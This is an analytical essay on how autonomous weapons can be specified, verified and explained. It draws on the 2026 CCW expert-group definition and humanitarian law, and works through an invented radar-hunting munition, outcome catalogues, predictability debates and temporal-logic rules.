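# Verifying and explaining what autonomous weapons do

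## What an autonomous weapon does and what there is to check

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed to shoot down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Phalanx searches for and detects a target, evaluates the threat, tracks the target, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input. Armed forces have mostly used weapons like it against missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Machine learning now lets weapons look for a wider range of targets in more crowded surroundings.

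Since no person picks each target, people must decide in advance which results they will accept, and then find evidence that the weapon will produce them. Engineers, lawyers and soldiers have developed methods for gathering that evidence and for explaining afterwards why a weapon acted as it did.

### The definition and its loose ends

On 4 September 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a common description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Paragraph 25 of the group's report, which Sari examines in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting,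 and engaging a target", with loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator. An engagement is one use of force by the weapon against one target. Software that only recommends targets falls outside the description, because a person still decides whether to act on the recommendation. One example is Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that picks out objects in drone video and satellite images.

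The wording leaves open which machines count as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, meaning parts that the weapon needs in order to work. Sari doubts that "operating together" is as strict. In a network of sensors and launchers, one node may spot a target, another confirm it and a third fire. These roles may change from hour to hour, so it may be impossible to say in advance which machines need to be tested as part of the weapon.

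The word "capable" also covers a wide range of systems. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, the group's chair said that the test is what a system can do, whatever its makers intended. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call the result far too broad, since even a missile interceptor can kill if its debris lands on a town. They also object that, on a strict reading, any definition based on what a system "can" do excludes a weapon whose targeting has broken down, which is the kind people most need to check.

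States also argued about weapons that humans send against a "specific group of targets", which the paragraph excludes. By the chair's reading, the exclusion covers a group that the attackers have picked out, such as one particular formation, but not a class of objects from which the machine makes its own choice. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Ireland's objection, made four days earlier, that an operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer and farther a weapon travels.

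None of this is treaty law. The convention's review conference in November 2026 gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### An invented munition

An example helps to keep the methods concrete. Everything about the following weapon is invented, including its numbers.

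A small winged munition searches for one type of air-defence radar, which the enemy mounts on a lorry. Its crew launches it into a square of countryside 10 km by 10 km, where it may search for up to 60 minutes. The square holds 1,000 vehicles. Five carry the radar, and the rest are army lorries, buses, tractors, ambulances and cars. The munition has a radio receiver that picks up radar signals and a camera that feeds a neural network, a program trained on example pictures to recognise the radar vehicle. It has one warhead and dives once. After launch, nobody chooses or approves the vehicle it hits.

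Paragraph 25 covers this munition because the crew names a class of vehicle, the machine finds the individual one, and a radar vehicle has people in it. This is a fairly easy case for an autonomous weapon, because a radar vehicle's military status does not change from hour to hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, counts military radars among objects that are military by their nature. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to its route.

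### From activation to effect

People do much of the targeting work before launch. Any weapon that finds its own targets needs a target profile, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) divides the labour between people and the weapon. People write the profile, judge that objects of that kind are lawful targets and set how close a match must be. The weapon then gathers the information, assesses the match and selects one particular object. A mistyped coordinate or an outdated profile at activation undermines every later step. Such mistakes are also the easiest to catch, because the munition is still on its launcher and a second crew member can read the settings back.

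Once the munition is flying, it senses its surroundings with a camera, which turns light into pixels, and a receiver, which turns radio waves into measurements of frequency and timing. Fog, smoke, a scratched lens or jamming can ruin this sensing. A built-in self-test will catch a dead camera but may well pass one that delivers plausible, slightly blurred pictures. A maintenance technician might have spotted the blur before launch.

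Next, the software has to detect that there is a vehicle-sized object in the field. When it fails, it usually gives no sign of the failure. If it misses a radar under camouflage netting, the radar never becomes a candidate target. The crew cannot tell whether the munition missed all five vehicles or searched an empty square, but a tester who parked the vehicles can.

The munition then has to identify the object. If it looks at every vehicle within its hour, it has 3.6 seconds for each. If its classifier recognises 90% of the true radar vehicles and mistakes only 1% of the others for one, a search of the whole square yields on average 4.5 correct matches and almost 10 false ones, because the other vehicles far outnumber the radar vehicles. Roughly two matches in three would be a lorry, a crane or something worse to hit. In an ordinary NATO strike, the operators must confirm just before firing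 that the object in front of them is the approved target. Here the machine makes that check, and there may be nobody in a position to see it go wrong during the flight.

Several vehicles may pass, and the munition must select one. A rule such as "take the highest score" will send it to a radar beside a clinic rather than to an almost equally good match in an empty field, unless the rule also accounts for what is near the target. The designer or the commander could notice this by reading the rule and thinking about the map.

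Before attacking, the weapon also checks that the conditions for using force hold at that moment, meaning that the vehicle is inside the square, time remains and the score is high enough. Harpy, an Israeli munition and the nearest real counterpart to the invented one, compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile systems and aborts if the radar stops emitting. Mistakes at this step tend to be ordinary software faults, such as a clock that restarts after a dip in power, and a software tester has a fair chance of finding them at a desk.

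The start of this munition's dive corresponds to the moment a bomber releases its bomb. The dive lasts some seconds, and the tracking software must stay on the same vehicle throughout. It may switch to a lorry parked alongside, or a bus may pull up nearby. If the video link survives, the crew will see this happen, but that is little use unless they can call off the dive.

The munition destroys its own camera when it hits, so someone else has to assess the damage, using another drone, a satellite or observers on the ground. A wrong assessment can also harm people, such as pilots who fly into the area believing that the radar is gone. If the munition hit the wrong vehicle, people living nearby may know well before the military does.

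### Four different questions

People often run together four things that one might want to know about such a weapon.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must and must not do. Say the specification forbids the munition to dive outside its square. Engineers can fly it at the boundary again and again, or analyse the code that compares its position with the limits. Either way they are holding the machine up against a sentence. (Military lawyers also speak of "target verification", by which they mean confirming that a particular object is a lawful target.)

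The specification itself may be wrong, so validation checks whether the specification and the system suit the real task. Suppose the specification is "attack vehicles of this type", and one of the five vehicles is in a scrapyard, stripped of its electronics, next to a hut where a family lives. Verification would find no fault if the munition destroyed that vehicle, because the attack would meet the specification.

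Prediction concerns what a weapon will do in a particular use. If fog covers half the square, for example, the commander needs to know the odds of each outcome if the crew launches now. With a better classifier than the one above, there might be a 60% chance of hitting a radar, a 5% chance of hitting something else and a 35% chance of finding nothing (these figures are also invented). Even if the munition has passed every trial in clear weather, the commander may not know the odds in fog.

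An explanation of a single output states why the system produced it, in terms that a particular person can use. After a strike on a mobile crane, for example, an investigator might ask why the munition selected that vehicle. "The network classified the crane as a radar because its folded boom resembled a radar's antenna mast" would be an explanation, if it is true.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) similarly distinguishes predictability from understandability. A system should do what people expect, and should do it for reasons they can follow. The ICRC notes that the July 2026 draft of the expert group's report also called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as separate properties.

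In practice, a weapon can be reliable without being explainable, or the reverse. If the munition's network picked the right vehicle in 998 of 1,000 varied trials, the weapon would be reliable even if no engineer could say which features the network relied on, and many commanders would accept it. If the munition instead had no camera and followed one rule, to dive at any transmitter within a certain frequency band, anybody could explain each strike in a sentence, but it would also dive at every cheap decoy the enemy switched on in that band. Landmines, which Lundgren and Wood point out meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, also have a mechanism that is easy to explain but cannot tell a soldier from a child.

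### Rules that people write and rules that networks learn

The munition's two sensors show why some components are much harder to inspect than others. Its receiver uses a rule that a person wrote. It reports a match if the signal's frequency, pulse length and the gap between pulses each lie between two stored limits. A reviewer can read all six limits, ask where each came from, and have a tester try values just inside and just outside them. If one is wrong, an engineer changes it and knows what else the change affects.

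The neural network behind the camera contains no such list. Its engineers trained it on labelled pictures, using a procedure that adjusted millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's scores agreed with the labels. In use, the network multiplies the brightness of the pixels by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, then repeats the process layer after layer until it produces a score. Anyone with the file can read every weight, but no single weight means "antenna", and a reviewer who read them all would learn almost nothing about how the network will score a picture of a crane.

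Testers cannot try every input an autonomous weapon might receive. A small greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^50,176 forms, a number with more than 120,000 digits. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these and have to rely on arguments about how the weapon would respond to the rest.

It can also be unclear what the network has learned. If most of the training pictures show the radar vehicle on bare sand, then sand may raise the score. Sari similarly argues that SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that learns the characteristics of target types before a strike, classifies targets using proxies for the features that matter legally. The network is also harder to repair, because retraining it to stop confusing cranes with radars changes many weights at once and may cause it to confuse something else.

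Hand-written code can also be too hard to follow once thousands of rules interact, and some learned models are small enough to read, so whether people can understand a system does not depend only on whether it was hand-written or learned. A weapon that keeps learning after its release to the troops poses a harder problem. Lundgren and Wood argue that such a system almost certainly could not undergo the testing that fielding requires, since it might alter its own program in use. The invented munition therefore has a frozen network, so it flies with the same weights that the testers examined.

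### Who needs the answers

The designer wants to know which part caused an error, and has weeks to look through the code and the training pictures. The tester, ideally from outside the design team, wants to know how often the munition fails and in what conditions. The legal reviewer has to judge before fielding whether its use would break the law, usually on evidence that other people gathered. The commander needs to know about one launch, and has only minutes and no access to the code. The investigator needs to know about a single dive after the strike, and may have a damaged memory chip and some witnesses to work from.

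An image showing which pixels affected the score might help the designer but would be useless to the commander. According to earlier research cited by Lundgren and Wood, what makes a good explanation depends on who is asking and for what task.

Other states also have questions, chiefly whether a rival's weapon stays within the limits the rival has announced, but they have the least information for answering them. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record, before the expert group adopted its report, its understanding that nothing in the text requires a state to share source code or training data.

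## Which outcomes to require and which to forbid

Before anyone can check the munition, someone has to write down what it should achieve, what harm its users will tolerate and what must never happen. These criteria come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, from safety policy, and from rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its troops may use force. IHL supplies fewer of them than one might expect. For example, it does not forbid an army to blow up its own lorries by mistake, which every army would make a high priority to prevent.

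### A catalogue of outcomes

The articles in this table belong to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, although they accept many of its rules as binding custom.

| Group | Outcome | Example with the munition | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Attack on civilians or civilian objects | It dives at a bus | IHL: distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) |
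| Forbidden | Attack on a specially protected site or vehicle | It dives at an ambulance | IHL: Articles 12, 21, 53 and 56 |
| Forbidden | Attack on the wounded or surrendering | It dives at soldiers who have left their vehicle with their hands up | IHL: Article 41 |
| Forbidden | Attack on friendly forces | It dives at its own side's radar | Rules of engagement, safety policy |
| Forbidden | Attack outside the permitted area or time | It dives 300 metres beyond the square, or in minute 61 | Rules of engagement, US Directive 3000.09 |
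| Forbidden | Attack after an order to stop | It receives the order and dives anyway | Rules of engagement; IHL: duty to cancel (Article 57) |
| To be limited | Collateral damage | It hits the radar and kills a passer-by | IHL: proportionality and precautions (Articles 51 and 57) |
| To be limited | Escalation | It hits a radar that belongs to a neutral state | Political orders, rules of engagement |
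| To be limited | Unexploded munitions | It lands in a field with a live warhead | Protocol V to the CCW, safety policy |
| Desired | Military effect | It puts a working radar out of action | Mission orders |
| Desired | Safe abort | It finds nothing, disarms itself and comes down in an empty place | Directive 3000.09, safety policy |
| Desired | Usable record | It transmits its last pictures and scores before impact | Duty to investigate possible war crimes, safety policy |

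Calling an outcome "forbidden" means that the designers count every occurrence of it as a failure. It cannot mean that they have reduced its probability to zero, which no maker of shells or missiles has done either. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

The list has to include desired outcomes because a munition that never dives would satisfy every prohibition. Desired outcomes can also conflict with the prohibitions. If a munition aborts and comes down with a fuse that failed to disarm, it leaves an unexploded warhead that a farmer may later find. If it destroys itself in the air instead, it scatters fragments over whatever is below. The designers have to choose between these outcomes based on whether the square is mostly forest or mostly villages.

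Escalation is the outcome that engineers find hardest to handle, because it depends on what the other side thinks. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a Russian radar station at Armavir that gives warning of ballistic missiles. American officials told reporters they worried that Russia might see the loss as a threat to its nuclear deterrent. People had chosen that target, but a machine that matches radar signals against a library could not distinguish a nuclear warning radar from any other match. To keep the machine from targeting it, someone would have to leave that radar out of the library.

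### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction allows attackers to direct their attacks only at military objectives and combatants, never at civilians. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The stripped radar vehicle in the scrapyard probably meets neither condition. If attackers doubt whether something that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is helping the enemy's military action, they must presume that it is not.

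Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the results of an attack are not enough to show whether it was proportionate. There is also no agreed way to weigh the destruction of a military target, such as a radar, against civilian lives. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used a limit on expected civilian casualties, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, above which a more senior officer had to approve a strike. The limit determined only who had to judge whether the strike was proportionate.

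With an autonomous weapon, it also matters whether the commander judges the launch as a whole or each strike the weapon could make. In an invented example, four of the five radars the munition could attack stand in open fields and the fifth stands beside a clinic, where a strike would kill three civilians. If the munition is equally likely to find any of the five, a hit will kill 0.6 civilians on average. A commander might accept that average for the launch but refuse the strike beside the clinic if asked about it separately. It seems safer to require that every strike the munition could make be acceptable by itself, which here means drawing a no-strike circle around the clinic before launch.

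The rules on precautions require effort. Under Article 57, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive. A crew that loses its radio link at launch can do little to cancel or suspend the attack, so it has to compensate beforehand by limiting the weapon to a shorter flight or a smaller area.

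All three rules bind the people who decide on an attack, and lawyers judge those people on the information they reasonably had. A crew has not necessarily broken the law if it took every feasible precaution and its munition still destroyed a crane, but it may well have done so if it launched with a camera it knew was faulty, even if the munition hit a radar by luck. The catalogue is therefore stricter than the law about results and includes too little about conduct, and a military needs evidence on both.

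### Unintended engagements

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, covers most of the forbidden outcomes with the term "unintended engagement". The January 2023 version, which replaced the 2012 original, defines this as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of American operations. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to such engagements. Jamming, decoys and other enemy tricks are among the possible causes of failure, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a strike on a bus by saying that the enemy fooled the sensor.

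Under the directive, a weapon should also complete its engagements within the time and area its users intended, and otherwise stop or seek further input from an operator. Senior officials must approve some weapons before development and again before fielding, based on evidence about these and other points.

The definition depends on what people intended, which makes it awkward to apply when nobody picked the individual target. The crane is an easy case, since no commander meant to hit one. The scrapyard radar is harder, because the commander told the munition to attack vehicles of that type, and it did. One can answer that the commander meant only working radars, but a tester can't measure an intention that exists only in the commander's head. The definition is useful only if commanders and designers write down their intentions in some detail before launch, including exceptions that would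 seem too obvious to mention to a human pilot.

### What the expert group, the Red Cross and states would require

Much of the international argument is about whether existing law already covers enough of the outcomes that should be required or forbidden. Many governments favour a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest.

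The July 2026 draft of the expert group's report followed that pattern. According to the ICRC, it prohibited the use of a weapon if users cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects in an attack as IHL requires. It also called for human judgement and control, testing in realistic and variable environments, and weapons that are adequately predictable and reliable in identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

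The ICRC supported this as a basis for negotiation but asked for two additions in August. One would ban any autonomous weapon that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts contained that restriction, but the July draft dropped it.

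The Red Cross also wants limits on where autonomous weapons are used. The introduction to *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026; LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems) quotes the Red Cross's recommendation that forces use them in "only situations in which civilians and civilian objects are not present". The invented munition would meet the limit on target type but not the one on place, because its square contains buses and ambulances.

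States changed the draft in the final week. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained to a preparatory meeting for the review conference that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been lost. At the same meeting, the group's chair listed what the adopted report contains: prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures on responsibility, and measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life. The risk measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which is looser than the requirement of adequate predictability in July.

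Governments also disagree about what they adopted. According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye said before the group adopted the report by consensus that paragraphs containing the word "must" only restate duties a state already has. It also said that the references to human control do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may carry out functions by itself within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. That last point is a fair description of how the munition works.

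Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions, that each state should decide how its forces exercise control, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. Britain wanted further work based on existing IHL, and Austria wanted a negotiated protocol that keeps humans in control at all times. China supported developing new rules by consensus, but it may want to ban very little. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as having several characteristics together, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. A manufacturer could escape that description by fitting an off switch, which most militaries would want anyway. The United States has preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Its Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but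 does not fix a level.

### The result of the November 2026 review conference

The CCW review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. It did not authorise the negotiation of a treaty. JURIST reports that states put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is over.

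Most of the states that spoke had wanted more. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 parties as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. But the conference decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. The lawyers' and diplomats' newsletter Spoiler Alert, whose editor favours a treaty, followed the last night closely. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the text on the screen at about two in the morning still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and both were gone by half past three.

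For at least the next two years, the catalogue of required and forbidden outcomes will rest on existing international humanitarian law and each military's own orders. One state could bar a munition from any map square that contains a road while another sent the same munition over a town, and both could claim to be following the law.

### Human performance as the yardstick

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons should be compared with human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he conceded that machines would not behave perfectly in battle but thought they could eventually behave better than people. A machine does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It does not get frightened or angry, and it does not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations.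 Arkin cited a survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army's Surgeon General, published in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. If a weapon would do less harm than these troops, a rule that keeps it off the battlefield would lead to more civilian deaths.

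This is a serious argument, and people who demand that a weapon never hit a civilian have to explain why they accept artillery. But the result of the comparison depends on how mistakes are counted. In the invented example from before, 100 launches of the munition produce 60 hits on radars, 5 hits on something else and 35 flights that find nothing. If 100 sorties by piloted aircraft destroy 84 radars and hit something else 6 times, the munition makes fewer mistakes per 100 flights (5 against 6) but more per 100 radars destroyed (about 8.3 against 7.1). Supporters and opponents of the munition could each choose the rate that suited them.

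The number of flights matters too. Munitions are cheaper than pilots, so an army may fly more missions with them. If it replaces 100 sorties a month with 400 launches, mistaken strikes rise from 6 to 20 a month, even though the error rate per flight falls from 6% to 5%. Identical machines also make the same mistakes. If the network confuses a common model of crane with a radar, every munition in the stockpile will do so until somebody notices, whereas a pilot's mistake may affect only one crane.

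Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible, not just to match the average soldier. If the crew could keep a video link open and call off bad dives, it would have to do so even if the munition alone outperformed most pilots. Arkin's comparison is still useful as a minimum, since it would be hard to justify fielding a weapon that does worse than the people it replaces.

Different outcomes in the catalogue seem to need different standards. Engineers can control almost completely whether the munition dives outside its square or fails to act on a stop order it has received, so an absolute limit makes sense for those outcomes, and comparing the munition with a careless pilot would only lower the standard. Nobody can control misidentification as tightly, so a military needs to cap the error rate and compare the munition with the best alternative it could feasibly use.

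### Whether "predictable" can be a legal standard

A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit can hardly judge whether the expected harm is excessive, so many delegations wanted to require that autonomous weapons be "adequately predictable". The expert group repeatedly considered such wording but failed to agree on it. Rain Liivoja, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, examines the idea in a forthcoming article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

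Liivoja finds two points in favour of predictability as a standard. It has a basis in existing international humanitarian law, and engineers can assess it. The objections are that the word is open-ended, that the criteria are hard to set in advance, that armed forces gain from being unpredictable to the enemy, and that predictability overlaps with reliability, traceability and explainability. National policies on military AI mostly avoid the term.

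People use "predictability" to mean two things. Technical predictability means that the system performs as it did in testing. Operational predictability means that someone can foresee what it will do in a real place, with traffic and an enemy who reacts. The munition's frozen network is predictable in the narrow technical sense because it always gives the same score to the same picture, but the crew does not know which pictures it will receive in the next hour.

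Requiring a weapon to be predictable need not sacrifice surprise, because only the people who launch it need to predict what it will do. A munition could choose its search path at random, so that the enemy never knew where it would appear, while its crew knew quite precisely the odds that it would hit a radar, hit something else or find nothing. But an enemy who learns which features raise the network's score can build decoys or disguise a radar, and publishing detailed performance figures may help them do so.

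A bigger problem is that a requirement of predictability leaves open which outcomes are acceptable. A munition that hit an ambulance on every tenth flight would be highly predictable. The requirement must therefore also limit which predicted outcomes are acceptable. It also has to state how uncertain the prediction may be, because an estimate of 5% that is almost certainly between 4% and 6% is a better basis for a decision than an estimate of 5% that could be 20%. Liivoja concludes that a future instrument should spell out what predictability requires. That seems right, and it applies equally to the phrase "can be understood" in the chair's summary of the adopted report, a phrase that may be even vaguer.

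### The objection from human dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that met every target in the catalogue. In August 2026 the United Nations secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people (Al-Monitor, 2026). JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

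Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a version of the argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. On this view, killing somebody is permissible only if the killer grasps that a human life is at stake and decides that taking it is justified. A machine can do neither, so a soldier killed by one is wronged, even if a human enemy could lawfully have shot the same soldier at the same moment. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* adds the concern that people who hand over the decision lose some of their own moral agency.

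One reply to the dignity argument is that war has long killed people anonymously, since a gunner who shells a map reference never sees who is there. Its defenders answer that somebody at least chose that place and that moment. But somebody also chose to send the munition into the square, knowing that it would probably kill a radar's crew. Both sides therefore have to say how specific the human judgement must be, and it is not clear why a map reference is specific enough and a class of vehicle within 100 square kilometres is not.

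A harder reply to the dignity argument is that if an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians, insisting on human killing would mean letting more civilians die for the sake of how soldiers are killed. One can hold that position, just as many people think torture is wrong even where it would save lives. The disagreement is about whether a wrong in the way a person dies can outweigh a number of deaths, which field trials cannot settle.

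The objection does lead to one rule that an inspector could check, the Red Cross's proposed ban on target profiles that represent people. A reviewer can read a profile and see whether it describes a vehicle or a human body. The rule is a compromise, though, because it still permits a munition whose profile describes the radar lorry, even though the three or four people inside die without anyone having considered them individually.

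### The catalogue in two kinds of war

The scenario compendium comes from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and covers land, sea and air operations, in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups. Persi Paoli and colleagues give no legal conclusions, so that ministries can use the scenarios to work out their own. Earlier UNIDIR research found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons are old disagreements about IHL that the new weapons amplify. Two further invented cases, one for each kind of conflict, show how much the catalogue's requirements depend on the setting.

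In a war between two states, a crew launches the munition at noon. At 12:10, infantry from its own side capture one of the five radars and the soldiers operating it, and start driving the vehicle to the rear with the prisoners aboard. At 12:20, the munition finds the vehicle, correctly classifies it as the right type and dives. The vehicle is inside the square and the hour is not up. The strike would also satisfy the restriction the Red Cross wants, because a radar is military by nature. But it kills friendly troops and prisoners, and both outcomes are forbidden.

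A more accurate network would not have helped. A stop order might have, if the infantry could reach the munition's crew and the crew could reach the munition within ten minutes. A shorter search time would have been more likely to help, but the munition would have found fewer radars. The commander's information about the square was correct at noon and out of date by 12:10, so the time limit in the catalogue has to depend on how fast the front is moving. A 60-minute limit may be reasonable when the front has been still for weeks but reckless during an advance.

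In the other case, a government is fighting an armed group that has no radars but bolts machine guns onto pickup trucks. An officer proposes retraining the munition to look for those trucks. Additional Protocol I does not cover this conflict, but distinction, proportionality and precautions apply as customary law, so the forbidden outcomes stay the same. They are much harder to avoid because an armed pickup differs from an ordinary one only by its gun, and a length of irrigation pipe can look like a gun barrel. As in the search for radars, false matches could easily outnumber correct ones.

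Better training might reduce false matches, but it would not tell the commander where armed pickups are likely to be. Fighters who live at home tend to park their pickups there. A radar crew mostly keeps away from houses, whereas a pickup may be in a field at noon and outside a family's home an hour later. The commander would have to judge before launch that a strike on any armed pickup, anywhere in the square and at any time in the hour, would be proportionate. With villages in the square, it is hard to see how anyone could honestly make that judgment.

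## Writing the outcomes as rules a machine can be checked against

The catalogue forbids the munition to attack outside its permitted area, but to judge a flight, a test engineer also has to know whether the limit applies to the munition or to the vehicle it hits, and how much satellite navigation error to allow for. People who settle these questions after the trials may well pick the answers that let the munition pass.

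A specification answers them in advance. Its writers choose quantities that the software can measure, set a threshold for each, state when it applies and decide what happens if a measurement is missing. For the munition, they might set five conditions on a dive (all the numbers are invented):

| Condition | What the software measures | Threshold | If the measurement is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
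| Position inside the area | Estimated position of the vehicle | At least 100 m inside the boundary | Do not dive |
| Time remaining | Time since launch, on two clocks | At most 59 min 40 s on both | Do not dive |
| Confirmed radar | The camera network's score and the receiver's signal match | Score of at least 0.97 in five pictures from different angles, and a signal match in the last 10 s | Do not dive |
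| No protected object | A detector for ambulances and protective emblems, and a stored list of clinics and similar sites | No detection within 150 m of the vehicle and no listed site within 300 m | Do not dive |
| No stop order | Authenticated messages from the crew | None since launch | Carry on for two minutes without contact, then abort |

The rule uses the vehicle's position rather than the munition's because a munition well inside the square could still dive at something outside it. It reserves the last 20 seconds of the hour for the dive. Requiring a recent signal keeps the munition from attacking the stripped vehicle in the scrapyard, which transmits nothing, but it also lets a radar crew avoid attack by switching off the radar.

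Missing information is easy to handle in the first four rows, because the munition can hold off. Silence from the crew is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nobody has sent a stop order or that the enemy is jamming the link. If the munition aborts as soon as it loses contact, a cheap jammer will defeat it. If it carries on, the crew cannot stop it. The two minutes are a compromise, and an officer, not a programmer, should choose the figure.

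Schipper's master's thesis, *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (2025), draws on eleven interviews with Dutch military staff. One interviewee thought thresholds were the hardest part, and wondered whether a system should fire at a recognition score of 97% or only at 99%. Another asked what such a score means. The chance that the network is right also depends on how many other vehicles are around, so the score does not measure that chance.

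It seems better to work backwards from the outcome. Suppose the commander will accept one wrong vehicle in every 20 matches, and the network recognises 60% of radar vehicles. A search of the whole square, with its five radars, yields three correct matches on average, so it can yield at most about 0.16 false ones on average. The square holds 995 other vehicles, so the network can mistake at most about one in 6,300 of them for a radar. Testers can then look for a score that achieves this rate, which might be 0.97 or 0.9999, or might not exist.

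### The rule in temporal logic

Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced to program checking in 1977. It extends ordinary logic, which combines statements that are true or false, with symbols for when those statements are true.

Suppose the munition's software runs ten cycles a second and records at each cycle whether each condition holds. The record of a whole flight is called a trace, and an hour's trace has 36,000 cycles. A temporal rule is true or false of a whole trace. The main rule for the munition is:

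G( release → ( Y(inside ∧ time ∧ radar ∧ ¬protected) ∧ ¬O(stop) ) )

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". G means "at every cycle of the flight", Y means "at the cycle just before", and O means "at this cycle or any earlier one". The word *release* is true at the cycle in which the software commits the munition to its dive. Under this rule, the munition starts a dive only if, one cycle earlier, the vehicle was inside the area, time remained, and the software had confirmed a radar and detected no protected object. The rule also requires that no stop order has arrived by then at any point in the flight, including the cycle in which the dive starts.

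In English, a rule that a confirmed radar must "precede" release could mean one cycle before or half an hour before. With O in place of Y, the rule would permit a munition to confirm a radar in minute 5, lose sight of it and dive at a bus in minute 40. But O is the right choice for the stop order, which should not expire after a tenth of a second.

The formula covers only the start of the dive. If the crew sends a stop order two seconds later, the munition can ignore it without breaking the rule, so the specification needs another one:

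G( (diving ∧ stop) → F≤1s(abort) )

F≤1s means "within one second". Both rules only restrict dives, so the specification should also require every flight to end in either a dive or a disarmed landing.

A computer can check a recorded trace against these rules almost instantly. Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that the software obeys the same rules, or use them to program a monitor that checks the munition in flight.

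### What the machine records and what is true

Every word in the formula refers to an entry in the munition's memory. Engineers sometimes call these entries the machine's beliefs, and they can be wrong. If the network gives a crane a high enough score while a real radar transmits nearby, *radar* is true of the crane. False navigation signals from the enemy can make *inside* true of a vehicle across the border. Mud over the red cross on an ambulance may leave *protected* false, and a jammed stop order never reaches the memory. In all these cases the trace satisfies the rule, but the catalogue forbids the result. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado made a mistake of this kind.

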